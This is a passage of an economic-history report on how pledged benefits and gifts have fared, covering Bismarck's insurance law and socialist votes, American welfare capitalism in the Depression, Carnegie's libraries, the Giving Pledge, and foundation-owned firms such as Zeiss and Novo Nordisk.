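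Until 1881, the socialist vote followed much the same trend whether a constituency would later gain many newly insured workers or few. In 1884, each additional percentage point of newly insured workers was associated with a rise of about 0.75 points in the socialists' share of the vote. A typical difference between constituencies in the share of newly insured workers (one standard deviation, or about 2.15 points) therefore corresponded to about 1.6 extra points for the socialists, compared with an average gain of 2.05 points. Kersting describes this as 80% of the average increase, but that does not mean the law caused 80% of it. Bismarck's allies, the conservatives and National Liberals, seem to have lost votes in the same places, but that estimate is less precise.

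The method can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere. If the law had made the government look kinder and cost the socialists one point in every constituency, Kersting's results would be the same. They show that the law helped the socialists more where it insured more people, the opposite of what one would expect if the newly insured were grateful to Bismarck. The results also depend on knowing who was insured beforehand, and Triola repeats a much higher estimate, that about two-thirds of all German workers already had some form of cover.

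The 1884 election took place shortly before the insurance started, so voters were reacting to the law itself, not to any sick pay they had received. Kersting argues that they gave the socialists credit for it. In its campaigns, the party often quoted Bismarck's admission about fear as proof that workers owed the reform to the socialists. Anyone who shares in order to remove a threat faces this problem, because recipients who realize why they are being given a share have a good reason to remain a threat.

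The reform also seems to have made the party more moderate. Soon afterwards, 19 of its 24 deputies were willing to support a government subsidy for steamship lines, which would bring work to the shipyards, even though the party opposed the colonial policy behind it. The socialists also held more than 1,000 meetings to persuade workers to join worker-run mutual health funds. About 800,000 people belonged to these funds in 1885, almost a fifth of everyone insured, even though employers contributed nothing to them.

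To check whether radicals had produced the gains instead, Kersting used the subscriber lists of *Der Sozialdemokrat*, the radical wing's banned newspaper. The law's effect on the vote was no larger in constituencies where the paper had subscribers. Kersting calls the evidence of moderation suggestive, which seems right, because the lists date from 1887 to 1890, after the reform, and a party that could operate legally only in elections and parliament had other reasons to become more parliamentary.

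In 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party, and Bismarck had to resign. His policy failed if he wanted to shrink the party, but it may have helped prevent a revolution, since a party that ran health funds had something to lose. The governments that followed kept the insurance half of his policy, but the ban on socialist organizations lapsed in 1890.

### War, inflation, dictatorship and division

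The socialists had voted against the health insurance law, and one of their leaders, Wilhelm Liebknecht, dismissed it as "scrap paper", according to Triola. By 1914 socialists and trade unionists sat on the boards of many local funds and worked in their offices, and the socialists had become some of the scheme's most committed defenders.

The benefits also grew. In 1916, during the First World War, the government lowered the pension age from 70 to 65, and in 1927 the democratic republic that followed the empire added unemployment insurance. The hyperinflation of 1923 wiped out most of the pension insurers' savings. A charity living off an endowment might well have closed, but the insurers still received contributions from workers and employers every week and used them to pay pensioners, though the pensions were very small at first.

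Germany's social insurance system proved more secure than the benefits it paid. In 1930 a coalition under a Social Democratic chancellor collapsed over how to fund unemployment insurance, and over the next two years the government cut benefits by emergency decree. In 1934 the Nazi regime abolished the insurance funds' self-administration and put its own appointees in charge. It drove out socialist and Jewish staff, and the Jews it deported lost their pensions. The regime kept the insurance for other Germans, and in 1941 it gave pensioners health cover.

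After 1945 East Germany merged its insurance into a single system, which the official trade unions ran. West Germany restored self-administration in the early 1950s, and in 1957 it tied pensions to wages, so that they would rise as the country grew richer. The governing parties won a large election victory a few months later, which reflected how many voters now drew a pension or expected to. When the two states reunited in 1990, the western system replaced the eastern one.

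Contributions were probably the main reason the insurance survived, since they are the only feature that every one of these governments kept. They brought in money that didn't depend on the ordinary budget. Workers who have paid in for thirty years can also say that they have earned their pensions, so a government that cancelled the pensions would look as if it were taking something away, not just declining to give. In the dictator games, most people who had the chance to take money that a stranger had earned left it alone.

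Self-administration gave unions, employers and thousands of officials a reason to defend the scheme, but it can't have been essential, because the insurance survived about seventeen years without it. Recipients' votes mattered a great deal in the two republics. They didn't matter under the Nazis, but the regime needed workers for its arms factories and didn't want to provoke them. One country's history can't show how much each factor mattered, because contributions and a large body of insured workers were present almost from the start.

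Funding the insurance through contributions also makes it depend on employment. When about six million Germans were out of work in the early 1930s, fewer people paid in while more needed help, and the government made its deepest cuts.

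## Company records: employers who gave benefits before the law required them

Bismarck's laws compelled German employers to pay towards their workers' insurance. The United States had no general law of this kind for old age or unemployment until 1935, but from the 1880s some American employers voluntarily provided housing, pensions, paid holidays or a share of the profits. Historians call this welfare capitalism. Employers could withdraw the benefits whenever they liked, and the Depression of the 1930s gave most of them a strong reason to. Their annual reports, pension booklets and staff magazines show which employers withdrew benefits.

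### What employers offered

Many firms started benefit schemes during the First World War, when workers were scarce and discontented, and dropped them in the recession that followed. Moriguchi (2003), in *Implicit Contracts, the Great Depression, and Institutional Change*, finds that the employers who kept their schemes developed them more systematically. At the end of the 1920s, several hundred large plants, employing roughly 15 to 20% of American production workers, combined benefits with training and some form of employee representation.

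In surveys of about 430 large plants, the share with group insurance rose from 7% in 1917 to 43% in 1926, and the share with disability funds rose from 19% to 50%. By 1926 about 370 firms had formal pension plans. Profit sharing remained rare, at under 5% of large plants in 1928. By then nearly 400 firms had "company unions". Workers elected representatives who met managers regularly, but the company paid for the arrangement and made the final decisions. Surveyed firms spent about 2% of payroll on benefits and related programmes. Moriguchi estimates that a firm with all fourteen programmes with known costs would have spent about 12%, or about 6% without profit sharing and supplementary bonuses, which were less common.

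Most benefits grew with years of service, so long-serving workers had the most to lose if their employer changed its mind. The law did not protect them, because courts consistently treated the benefits as gifts. International Harvester, a farm machinery maker, stated in its pension plan that the plan created no contract. The economist John R. Commons observed that an employer's promise "rested on the integrity of the company alone".

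### Pullman's town

George Pullman's company, which built and ran railway sleeping cars, bought 500 acres near Chicago in 1880 and built a factory and a town there. The town had parks, sewers, churches and brick houses for workers to rent. The United States Strike Commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company* says that the main object was to make money, and that the company expected pleasant surroundings to attract good workers and keep them content. According to the company's own statements in *The Strike at Pullman*, it set the rents to earn 6% on its investment.

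Orders collapsed in the depression of 1893. In *The Pullman Strike*, another part of its report, the commission found that the company cut wages by about 25% on average but left rents and managers' salaries alone. A worker earning $40 a month and paying $9 in rent would have had $31 left before the cut and $21 after it, about a third less. The commission also found that rents were 20 to 25% higher than for similar housing nearby, leaving aside the sanitation and scenery. The company replied, in a statement reproduced by the Illinois State Museum, that it was earning only 3.82% on the houses. Both could be true of a town that was expensive to build. Workers were free to move out, but they feared that the company would favour its tenants when work was short.

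The company could have afforded to be more generous. Its wage bill fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million in the year to July 1894, while its dividends rose from $2.5 million to $2.9 million. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission*, Pullman conceded that the company had made money that year and said he had refused arbitration on principle. The workers struck in May 1894. Railway workers across the country refused to handle Pullman cars, and the federal government ended the boycott with a court order and troops. According to the National Park Service's *National Historical Park*, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 1898 that the company's charter covered only manufacturing, and the company began to sell the rest of the town.

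Pullman kept providing housing throughout, but this did the workers little good. A benefit tied to a job can give an employer more power over its workers, and the rent helped the company recover some of the wages it still paid. The company had also refused to let workers buy land and build their own homes, which would have given them housing whose price it could not change.

### Ford's five dollars a day

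In January 1914 the Ford Motor Company raised minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5 for workers who qualified, and shortened the working day from nine hours to eight. It already had plenty of applicants. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) describes the company's difficulty as keeping the people it hired. In 1913 more than 50,000 workers left a workforce that averaged about 13,600, a turnover rate of 370%. The rate fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915. Daily absence fell from 10% in October 1913 to 2.5% in October 1914. A recession around Detroit also made people keener to keep their jobs, and may explain up to half of the fall in turnover in 1914.

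The higher pay came with conditions. Women didn't qualify, nor did most men under 22, and the company soon added a requirement of six months' service. About 150 inspectors from its Sociological Department visited workers at home. They could disqualify someone for heavy drinking, gambling, an untidy house, unwholesome food or failing to save. A worker who reformed within thirty days got the full payment back. If he didn't, the company gave some or all of the money to charity. By the company's own account, 69% of workers qualified within six months and 87% within a year.

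The company expected the plan to cost $10 million in 1914, about half its forecast profit. Instead, profits rose from $27 million in 1913 to $32 million in 1914 and $40 million in 1915. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker increased by 40 to 70% beyond the existing trend. Lower turnover explains little of this. Most jobs took minutes to learn, so replacing a worker cost the company at most about a week's pay. On that basis, lower turnover saved about 16 cents per worker per day, or 6% of the cost of the raise. More of the gain seems to have come from harder work. A foreman named Klann recalled that managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines".

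Despite these figures, the raise may not have paid for itself. Ford was introducing the moving assembly line in the same months, so comparing output before and after January 1914 can't separate their effects. The company's cost books also show that labour costs per Model T chassis rose from $17 in December 1913 to $24 a year later. Total costs fell only because of cheaper materials, partly because Ford had started making parts it used to buy. The raise probably increased the labour cost of a car, but it could still have been profitable if it kept an expensive new production system running smoothly, which is close to what Raff and Summers conclude.

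Ford later wrote that no charity was involved and called the raise "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made". He owned 58.5% of the company and could have chosen to be generous, but the other shareholders, some of whom were willing to sue him, don't seem to have objected seriously. Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, found the theories in which high wages pay for themselves implausible in this case. He came to favour the threat explanation, arguing that the company shared its profits because its workers might act together against it. An assembly line makes that threat more serious, since a few people who stop work can hold up everybody else.

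The company called the extra pay profit sharing, making clear that it might stop if profits fell, and at first committed to it for only one year. It abandoned the plan in 1921 (Moriguchi 2003, *Did American Welfare Capitalists Breach Their Implicit Contracts?*). By then inflation had wiped out much of the gain. On the price index that Raff and Summers use, $5 in 1920 bought about as much as $2.35 had bought in 1914, almost exactly the old wage. Ford had raised the minimum to $6 in 1919, but that made up for only a small part of the loss. High pay lasted better in the industry as a whole. Other carmakers copied Ford's wages as they adopted its methods, and by 1928 they paid almost 40% more than the rest of manufacturing.

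### What employers cut in the Depression

American industrial production halved between 1929 and 1932. Moriguchi finds that the leading welfare capitalists tried to keep their promises for the first two years. They stopped hiring, shared out the remaining hours and cut executives' salaries, hoping the slump would be short. In the autumn of 1931 they began cutting wages, and by 1933 most had withdrawn benefits and dismissed workers in large numbers. In 1934 the National Industrial Conference Board, an employers' research body, asked 233 establishments which programmes they had ended.

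| Programme | Share discontinued |
|---|---|
| Employee share ownership | 52% |
| Paid holidays for wage earners | 43% |
| Profit sharing | 35% |
| Home purchase plans | 24% |
| Pensions | 6.8% |
| Company unions | 5.7% |
| Group life insurance | 1.2% |

The survey missed plans that employers had reduced or suspended, and people who had dropped out of plans that were still running, so pensions and insurance may not have been as safe as they look here. Workers typically lost their record of service, and the benefits that went with it, after six or twelve months without work. A company could therefore keep its pension plan while half the workforce lost any claim on it. Office staff did better than factory workers. Only 8.5% of plans giving salaried employees paid holidays had ended.

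To find out why some employers cut more than others, Moriguchi compared fourteen large manufacturers between 1920 and 1940. Moriguchi deliberately favoured rich and committed firms because they were the best able to keep their promises. The firms were ranked by how firmly they had committed themselves before the slump, through measures such as benefit funds, company unions and long-running programmes. They were also ranked by how far their sales, profits and share prices fell, and by how badly they broke their promises. The last ranking combined wage cuts, job losses, cancelled programmes and a lack of emergency relief. Eleven of the firms fell into three groups.

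| Firms | Earlier commitment | Slump | Promises broken | Labour relations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble, Du Pont, Standard Oil of New Jersey, Kodak | Strong | Milder | Few | Mostly free of outside unions |
| General Electric, International Harvester, Bethlehem Steel, Goodyear | Strong | Severe | Some | Outside unions won, but 26 to 45% voted for company-based ones |
| General Motors, U.S. Steel, Ford | Weak | Severe | Many | Outside unions won detailed contracts |

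How hard the slump hit a firm mattered most to whether it kept its promises. Across the whole sample, commitment was almost unrelated to broken promises (the rank correlation was −0.14, where −1 would mean that more committed firms always broke fewer). IBM had committed itself weakly but kept its programmes because its business hardly suffered. Commitment made a visible difference only among firms that the slump hit hard.

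The link between broken promises and the depth of the slump is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier draft, Moriguchi wrote that the sample was too small to test for statistical significance. The measure of broken promises also includes job losses, and a firm that loses 70% of its sales will dismiss more people than one that loses 30%, however seriously it takes its obligations. Part of the link therefore comes from how broken promises were measured.

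General Electric (GE) and General Motors make a closer comparison, since sales fell by 67% at GE and 71% at General Motors. GE had put more than $12 million into a pension trust by 1929, and it paid its pensions through the slump without changing the terms. The trust protected only pensions, but the foundations and staff trusts that own some companies can protect much more. GE also set up an unemployment fund and ran it jointly with its workers. But it eventually cut wages by 10%, dismissed more than half of its workforce, and ended paid holidays and a 5% pay supplement for factory workers. It restored the supplement in 1934 and the holidays in 1935.

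GM had no company union before 1933 and no pension plan for factory workers. Its main benefit was a savings plan in which the company added 50 cents to each dollar a worker put in, provided the worker stayed and left the money alone for five years. GM dropped the guaranteed minimum return in 1930, suspended the plan in 1932, and later revived it with half the company contribution. Of the workers who had joined in 1928, 82% got none of the company's money, because they had lost their jobs or needed their savings early. The forfeited money went back to GM, which made a profit on the plan in 1933 and 1935.

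Neither company was close to failure. Both made a profit throughout the slump, and in 1931 and 1932 both paid out more in dividends than they earned, although GM cut its dividend sharply in 1932. Both had some choice about who should bear the losses, and factory workers' benefits were among the easiest things to cut.

### Japan's milder slump

Large Japanese employers ran similar schemes in the 1920s, some copied from American firms. The schemes covered at most a fifth of production workers, much as in the United States. But Japan's industrial production fell by less than 10% between 1929 and 1931, and recovered by 1933. Moriguchi uses the difference between the two countries' slumps as a natural experiment, though not an ideal one, to study how a deep slump affects voluntary promises.

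Japanese firms dismissed people too, but many gave them a retirement allowance. Among workers who received one, the average was 41 days' pay in 1929 and more than 182 days' pay in 1931, when the law required 14. The average rose partly because firms were offering extra money to long-serving workers who agreed to leave. The share of dismissed workers who received anything fell from 72% to 60%. Average spending on benefits and other personnel programmes was about 32 yen per employee in a 1926 survey and 42 yen in a 1931 survey, but the two surveys covered different companies.

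Employers also limited the cost by making the promise to fewer people. They hired more workers on permanently temporary terms, whom they could dismiss without notice or an allowance. Managers described these workers as a buffer that protected the regular staff. Caesar had similarly kept Rome's grain ration affordable by reducing the number of recipients.

The two countries differed in many ways besides the slump. Japan's government was more hostile to unions, for example, and its workers may have had different expectations of employers. Moriguchi accepts that such differences mattered but argues that none would have produced the outcome alone. A harder problem is that Japanese firms never faced a fall in production like the American one, and Moriguchi suspects that many would have broken their promises if they had.

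In 1936 a Japanese law required firms with 50 or more employees to set up retirement allowance funds, so later payments were no longer purely voluntary, but employers kept a good deal of discretion. According to Moriguchi's *The Evolution of Employment Relations in U.S. and Japanese Manufacturing Firms, 1900-1960*, large Japanese manufacturers still relied mainly on self-enforcing contracts in the early 1960s, while their American counterparts had detailed, legally enforceable ones by then.

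### Keeping unions out or getting better work

Historians disagree about what American employers wanted from these schemes. Stuart Brandes and Irving Bernstein see them mainly as a way to divide workers and keep unions out, and think they would have failed even without the Depression. David Brody thinks they might have survived if the Depression had been milder. Others on Brody's side stress that employers wanted a more stable and productive workforce, which could also benefit the workers.

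Good evidence supports the first view. Union membership fell by 14% between 1922 and 1928, while the number of workers in company unions doubled. A Senate committee later found that GM had spent more than $1 million on spies, strikebreaking and munitions between 1933 and 1936. But GM was one of the least committed firms, so its conduct is weak evidence about Kodak's.

The efficiency view fits the design of the schemes better. Benefits rose with length of service, and leading employers combined them with apprenticeships of up to five years. GE's studies found that losing a semi-skilled machine operator could cost more than losing a skilled craftsman, because operators learned most of what they knew on the job. An employer who cared only about unions had little reason to spend so much on training.

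Both motives would have weakened in 1932. About a quarter of the American labour force was out of work, so few people would quit a job, and unions were weak. Employers therefore had less to gain from benefits when they could least afford them. The union threat returned in 1933, when a new law recognized workers' right to bargain collectively, and GE restored its benefits over the next two years. Business was also recovering by then, so the timing doesn't show which motive mattered more.

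### Companies that kept their schemes

The historian Sanford Jacoby argued in 1997 that welfare capitalism had survived Roosevelt's New Deal at a number of large firms. His examples included Kodak and the retailer Sears, whose profit-sharing pension fund dated from 1916. He suggested that these firms had taken their schemes more seriously in the 1920s than other firms had, and had suffered less in the Depression. Moriguchi designed the fourteen-firm study partly to test this idea, and the results broadly support it.

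Kodak's sales fell by less than half, and it kept its programmes and workforce fairly intact. It was already spending more on benefits than most of the other firms. It also kept the same profit-sharing formula in good years and bad, because managers were "deathly afraid" that workers would see any change as a broken promise. Procter & Gamble had guaranteed employment to some of its workers since the early 1920s and cut few of its benefits. Both companies still had no outside unions well after the Second World War.

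The surviving companies' record is the best evidence here that voluntary benefits can last, but it isn't strong evidence of goodwill. These companies could afford the benefits they had promised, and they had a growing reason to keep them. From 1935 the law let workers choose an outside union by a vote and gave them a federal board to protect that choice. If Kodak had cut its benefits, its workers could easily have responded by voting in a union.

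### What replaced the promises

In Moriguchi's study, all eight of the hardest-hit firms dismissed many workers and ended a significant part of the benefits they had offered. Keeping their promises had become expensive, and dismissed workers could no longer punish the company by working less or leaving. Benefits funded with money already set aside, such as GE's pensions, were safer than those paid out of each year's income. Company unions gave workers some say over the cuts but could not prevent them.

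Workers reacted badly partly because employers had encouraged them to expect more. Some had lost savings or company houses as well as their jobs. William Leiserson, an expert on industrial relations, predicted in early 1933 that workers would look "to legislation and not to personnel management for a solution". In 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which created federal pensions and state unemployment insurance, and the Wagner Act, which banned company unions and protected independent ones. By 1941 more than 8 million workers belonged to trade unions.

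Moriguchi argues that none of this was inevitable, and that most of the leading employers could have kept their promises if the economy had begun to recover by 1931. But at least four-fifths of workers were outside those firms, and even then they would have depended on employers who had promised them much less. The new laws reached far more people, though they replaced some of what companies had provided. GE's pension plan for factory workers, which had come through the Depression unchanged, effectively ended once the federal pension arrived.

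Company benefits returned during and after the Second World War, often as part of union contracts. Unions had seen how employers used their discretion over benefits, and wanted holidays, insurance and job security to follow written rules based on length of service. In 1949 a court decision made benefits subject to collective bargaining, so unionized employers could no longer change them on their own.

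## Donors and foundations: gifts from private fortunes

American employers could cut benefits in the 1930s because they still controlled the money that paid for them. A rich donor can give up that control by handing the money, or the company that earns it, to somebody else. Some donors have done this permanently, while others have only announced that they will.

### Carnegie's argument

Andrew Carnegie, who made his fortune in steel, argued in two 1889 articles that the rich should give their money away while alive (reprinted in *The Gospel of Wealth*, Carnegie 2017). He thought competition would inevitably concentrate wealth in the hands of a few able managers, and that everyone was better off for it because goods became cheaper. He didn't want those managers to leave their surplus money to their children, because he thought large inheritances usually did children harm. He also opposed leaving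 it to the public at death, warning that "the man who dies thus rich dies disgraced." Lawsuits often defeated such bequests, and he saw no merit in giving up what nobody can keep.

Carnegie thought the rich should spend their money on behalf of the poor rather than simply hand it to them. He called the millionaire a trustee for the poor, who would spend the money "better than they would or could do for themselves". His example was the Cooper Institute in New York, which he thought did more good than Peter Cooper could have done by paying the same sum in wages. This view assumes that people who are good at making money are also good at deciding what others need. It also leaves the giver free to decide how much to give, and to whom.

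He did support one rule that would have bound people like him, an estate tax that would take at least half of a millionaire's fortune. The rich Americans Cohn and colleagues studied were also willing to give, but wanted lower taxes on large estates.

Carnegie gave away about $350 million, nearly 90% of his fortune. He probably had a distant threat in mind, since he presented his plan as a way to reconcile rich and poor without communism. But he gave much more than he needed to protect the rest, so conviction, including a wish to be honoured, explains his giving better than that threat does.

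### The strike at Homestead

In 1892 Carnegie's company broke the union at its steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania. Steel prices had fallen, and the manager, Henry Clay Frick, wanted to cut wages. Carnegie had publicly defended unions, but that May he wrote to Frick, "We are with you to the end," according to PBS's *The Strike at Homestead Mill*. Frick locked out 3,800 men and tried to bring in 300 armed Pinkerton guards by river. Seven workers and three guards died in the battle that followed, according to *1892 Homestead Strike* by the AFL-CIO, a union federation. State troops then took over the town, strikebreakers ran the works, and the union gave up in November.

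The AFL-CIO cites the historian David Brody's finding that daily wages for the most skilled workers at Homestead fell by a fifth between 1892 and 1907, while their shifts grew from eight hours to twelve. Their hourly pay therefore fell by almost half. The company made $106 million in the nine years after the strike, nearly twice what Carnegie and his foundation spent on library buildings worldwide.

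Carnegie made his first library gift in 1881, before the Homestead strike, so the programme didn't begin as an apology for it. But the strike changed how people saw the programme. One St. Louis newspaper wrote that ten thousand Carnegie libraries would not make up for the harm. Others pointed out that men who worked such long hours couldn't use a library. In List's dictator-game experiment, dictators gave less once they could also take. Carnegie took from his workers and gave to the public on a huge scale, so his gifts alone are a poor measure of how much he shared.

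### Libraries that towns had to pay for

Carnegie and his foundation gave about $56 million to build 2,509 public libraries, 1,681 of them in the United States, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Andrew Carnegie's Library Legacy* (2025). The gifts paid for the buildings, and each town had to provide a site and promise to spend 10% of the gift's value each year on running the library.

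Copp's *Carnegie Libraries* reproduces the resolution that town councils had to pass, which committed them to an annual property tax. Medford, Wisconsin, received $6,000 and agreed to continue the $600 a year it already spent on its library. At that rate a town would have spent as much as Carnegie after ten years, and five times as much after fifty. The American grants came to a little over $40 million, so the towns together promised about $4 million a year.

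Some taxpayers objected. In Connellsville, Pennsylvania, opponents wrote to Carnegie two days after the council imposed the tax in April 1900, complaining that the town could "ill afford" the debt. His office rejected the complaint because an elected council had approved the agreement.

Carnegie could have endowed the libraries instead, but he thought an endowed institution was "liable to become the prey of a clique" and that the public would lose interest, according to the New England Historical Society's *The Carnegie Libraries of New England*. Under his condition, the libraries depended on a local tax rather than on his heirs, his company or an invested fund, and the people who used them could vote for the councils that set the tax. A council that closed its library would also have been taking away something residents already had.

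The condition also discouraged towns that were unlikely to keep a library going. Carnegie Libraries Iowa, citing the historian George Bobinski, counts 225 communities that were offered money and declined it. Part of the programme's success therefore comes from which towns accepted, so the promise alone may have had a smaller effect than the survival rate suggests.

Not every town kept its promise, either. LHRT News' *The Women of Rutherford College North Carolina* (2026) describes a town that lost much of its commerce when its college moved away. The librarian struggled on for six years until she lost her eyesight, and by 1926 the library rarely opened. When she asked whether the building could become a community centre, Carnegie's secretary, James Bertram, replied that the community had "never kept its pledge".

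Such failures seem to have been the exception. *Carnegie Libraries 250* (Montilla, 2026) reports that 1,353 of the American libraries still operate, about 80% of those built. *Hundreds of Carnegie Libraries to Receive $10,000 Gifts* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025) counted about 1,280 that were open and acknowledged their link to Carnegie, roughly 750 of them in their original buildings. The count probably rose because the foundation found more libraries, not because any reopened. Medford's library moved down the street, and the local chamber of commerce now uses the old building. The towns' spending on libraries has therefore lasted better than the buildings Carnegie gave.

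The libraries brought modest gains for a one-time gift from Carnegie. A 1915 survey for the foundation found that many gave poor service because they had no trained librarians. Karger, in *The Long-Run Effect of Public Libraries on Children*, linked the grants to census records and found that access to a library in childhood added 0.10 years of schooling, or about five weeks, and raised non-wage income by 4%, but had no effect on wages. *Knowledge Access* compares towns that built a library with towns that qualified and applied but never built one, which should make the two groups fairly similar. Patenting rose by 7 to 11% in the towns with libraries over the next twenty years.

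### The Giving Pledge

In 2010 Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates began asking other billionaires to promise most of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 individuals, couples and families have signed. They choose their causes and, in the words of The Giving Pledge (2026), "give at their own pace". The promise isn't legally binding, and the organisers don't track who has kept it. The Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth has the same weakness. Sataua (2026) reports that the company describes it in a filing as voluntary and revocable.

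In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised to give away more than 99% of his wealth and wrote that his family would "give up nothing we need or want". The caring giver in the formal models never gave away even 1% of its income, so someone who promises 99% must either care about other people much more than that giver does, or want something else from giving, such as respect.

The most thorough check on the signers is *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues 2025), a review by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank. It measures each signer's gifts so far as a share of those gifts plus the signer's remaining wealth. Of the original American signers still alive, only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away at least half. They had given about $4.8 billion and had $2.9 billion left, so their share was about 62%. Thirty-two of the original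 signers were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283% since 2010, or by 166% after inflation.

The measure understates the generosity of people who gave early, because it values each gift at its price when given. If somebody with $10 billion gave away half in 2010 and the other $5 billion then grew by 283%, to about $19 billion, the formula would count that person as having given only 21%. Living signers can also still keep the promise in their wills. But waiting is a problem because a fortune can grow faster than its owner gives it away, and the recipients get nothing from the growth in the meantime.

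Signers who have died are a fairer test. Collins and colleagues found that 8 of 22 had kept their promise to give away at least half their wealth, including Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion before he died. Most of the others had fallen short, although some estates were still being settled. The sample is small, and nobody knows how much these people would have given if they hadn't signed. George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his fortune, according to Fortune (2026).

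Even when donors keep their promise, the money may not have reached anyone in need. About 80% of what the original signers gave went to private foundations, which can hold it for generations. The foundations of the living original signers held $120 billion in 2023. Their median payout that year was 9.2% of assets, well above the 5% that American law generally requires, so they weren't simply hoarding the money. But the donors' families often still control it, and donors get the tax relief when they put money into the foundation, even if no charity has received it yet.

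The Pledge's defenders say its main effect is on what the rich expect of each other. A spokeswoman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), that the Pledge had created "new norms of generosity" and mobilised billions of dollars. Its interim head, Taryn Jensen, said in 2026 that many signers had already met their commitments. Neither statement included a list of names that would settle the disagreement. Chuck Collins, a researcher at the think tank, doesn't want the Pledge to close and thinks it has been useful in getting donors to explain their giving in public.

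If norms are what matter, the recent decline in Giving Pledge signings is a bad sign. The American Bazaar, citing figures from the New York Times, reports that 113 families signed in the first five years, 72 in the next five and 43 in the five after that. Only four joined in 2024, though Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*, counts 14 in 2025. Thiel, an investor, has urged signers to withdraw and says joining now "feels way less important". Someone who signs to be admired has less reason to sign, or to keep the promise, once other billionaires stop admiring it. Buffett, however, called the Pledge "quite a success" in March 2026, according to Shibu (2026).

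Buffett's own promise now depends on his heirs. IBTimes UK's *'Not Guilt, but Rather Gratitude'* (2026) reported on 2 December that he had died aged 96, and that his three children would distribute his remaining shares, worth about $156.6 billion, to four foundations. He had given away more than $60 billion during his life, less than a third of the total. His giving also shows that a donor can keep a promise to give while dropping a recipient that had come to rely on the money. In the summer of 2026 he left out the Gates Foundation, which he had funded for years, and in November he gave $5.5 billion to his family's foundations instead, according to IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Gives $5.5B to Family Charities After Leaving Gates Foundation Out* (2026).

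### Giving away the company

Ernst Abbe was a physicist whose theory of the microscope had made the Carl Zeiss optical works in Jena, Germany, a success, and he became a partner in the firm. In 1889 he set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation, and over the next few years he transferred his ownership of the firm to it, though no law or strike forced him to. Abbe's father had worked very long shifts in a spinning mill, and Abbe thought his own wealth came largely from other people's work and from a public university.

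The foundation's statute of 1896 gave workers rights to paid holidays, pensions and a share of profits, and limited managers' pay to about ten times the average worker's. The eight-hour day followed in 1900. Abbe had written these benefits into the rules of the foundation, which owned the business, so a later manager couldn't withdraw them as easily as an American employer could. The rest of the profits supported the business, the university and the town.

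The foundation couldn't keep the firm intact after the Second World War. In 1945 American troops took many of its scientists and managers west before Soviet forces arrived in Jena, and the authorities in the Soviet zone later seized the works there. A second Zeiss company was established in West Germany under the foundation's name, and the two companies spent years in court over the right to use that name. They reunited after German reunification. The foundation still owns Zeiss and pays for scientific research, but the workers' benefits now come as much from ordinary German labour law and union agreements as from Abbe.

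Many Danish companies have similar owners, known as industrial foundations. The best known of these companies are the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Under Danish law the founder can't take the gift back, which makes the foundation a strong commitment. Economists might expect such companies to do badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if profits rise, and no outsider can buy the company and replace its managers.

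Research by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and co-authors suggests that foundation-owned companies do at least reasonably well. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that listed companies controlled by foundations performed no worse than others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. Part of this is probably selection, because founders give foundations companies that are already doing well.

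A company's survival also doesn't guarantee that the public shares in its gains. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three-quarters of the votes in Novo Nordisk but only a little over a quarter of the shares, so most of the dividends go to other investors. The foundation spends its part largely on research, which benefits patients and taxpayers only indirectly. Many Danish foundations must also look after the company before they give anything away, and some may support the founder's descendants. Employees seem to gain somewhat. Børsting and Thomsen (2017), in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour*, found that foundation-owned firms tended to pay better and keep their staff longer.

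John Spedan Lewis put the John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer, into a trust for its employees in 1929 and gave up his remaining control in 1950. He was paid for his shares, but slowly and without interest. The staff share the profits through an annual bonus, set at the same percentage of pay for everyone, and elect most of a council that can remove the chair. They can't sell their stake, so current workers can't profit from a sale at the expense of later ones.

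The trust has protected the staff's ownership much better than their income. The bonus was 20% of pay in 2008. In 2021 the company paid no bonus for the first time since 1953, and it paid none in 2023, 2024 or 2025. It had also closed its generous pension scheme in 2020. In 2023 the company considered bringing in an outside investor, which would have diluted the staff's ownership, but it later dropped the idea. Nobody broke a promise in those years, but a share of the profits isn't worth much when profits are low.

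### Google.org

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told investors in a letter before the company went public in 2004 that they intended to give about 1% of its equity and profits "in some form" to a foundation, along with employees' time. They hoped the foundation might one day do more for the world than Google itself.

In 2005 Google gave $90 million to a conventional charitable foundation and set aside 3 million shares, about 1% of the company, to be used over up to twenty years. But it did most of the work through Google.org, a division of the company. Google gave up the tax advantages of a charity so that Google.org could invest in start-ups and lobby governments. This structure also left Google in control of the money, with no independent trustees to insist on the 1%.

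Google.org began with ambitious plans to make renewable energy cheaper than coal and to spot epidemics early, but its form soon changed. In 2009 it got a new head and turned towards projects for Google's own engineers. The company ended the energy project in 2011 and stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015. Google.org has since worked mostly as an ordinary corporate donor, making grants to nonprofits and lending them staff.

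Whether Google kept the promise depends on whether donated products count. In the mid-2010s it said that it gave about $100 million a year in grants and about $1 billion a year in products, such as free advertising. Its parent company's profit in 2015 was about $16 billion, so the grants came to about 0.6% of profit, and the grants and products together to nearly 7%. Free advertising is useful to a charity, but it costs Google far less than the list price. The words "in some form" allowed either reading. Anthropic's fund has a similar structure, and AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) quotes a researcher's warning that this structure leaves decisions with the company and makes transparency voluntary.

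### Income, promises and control

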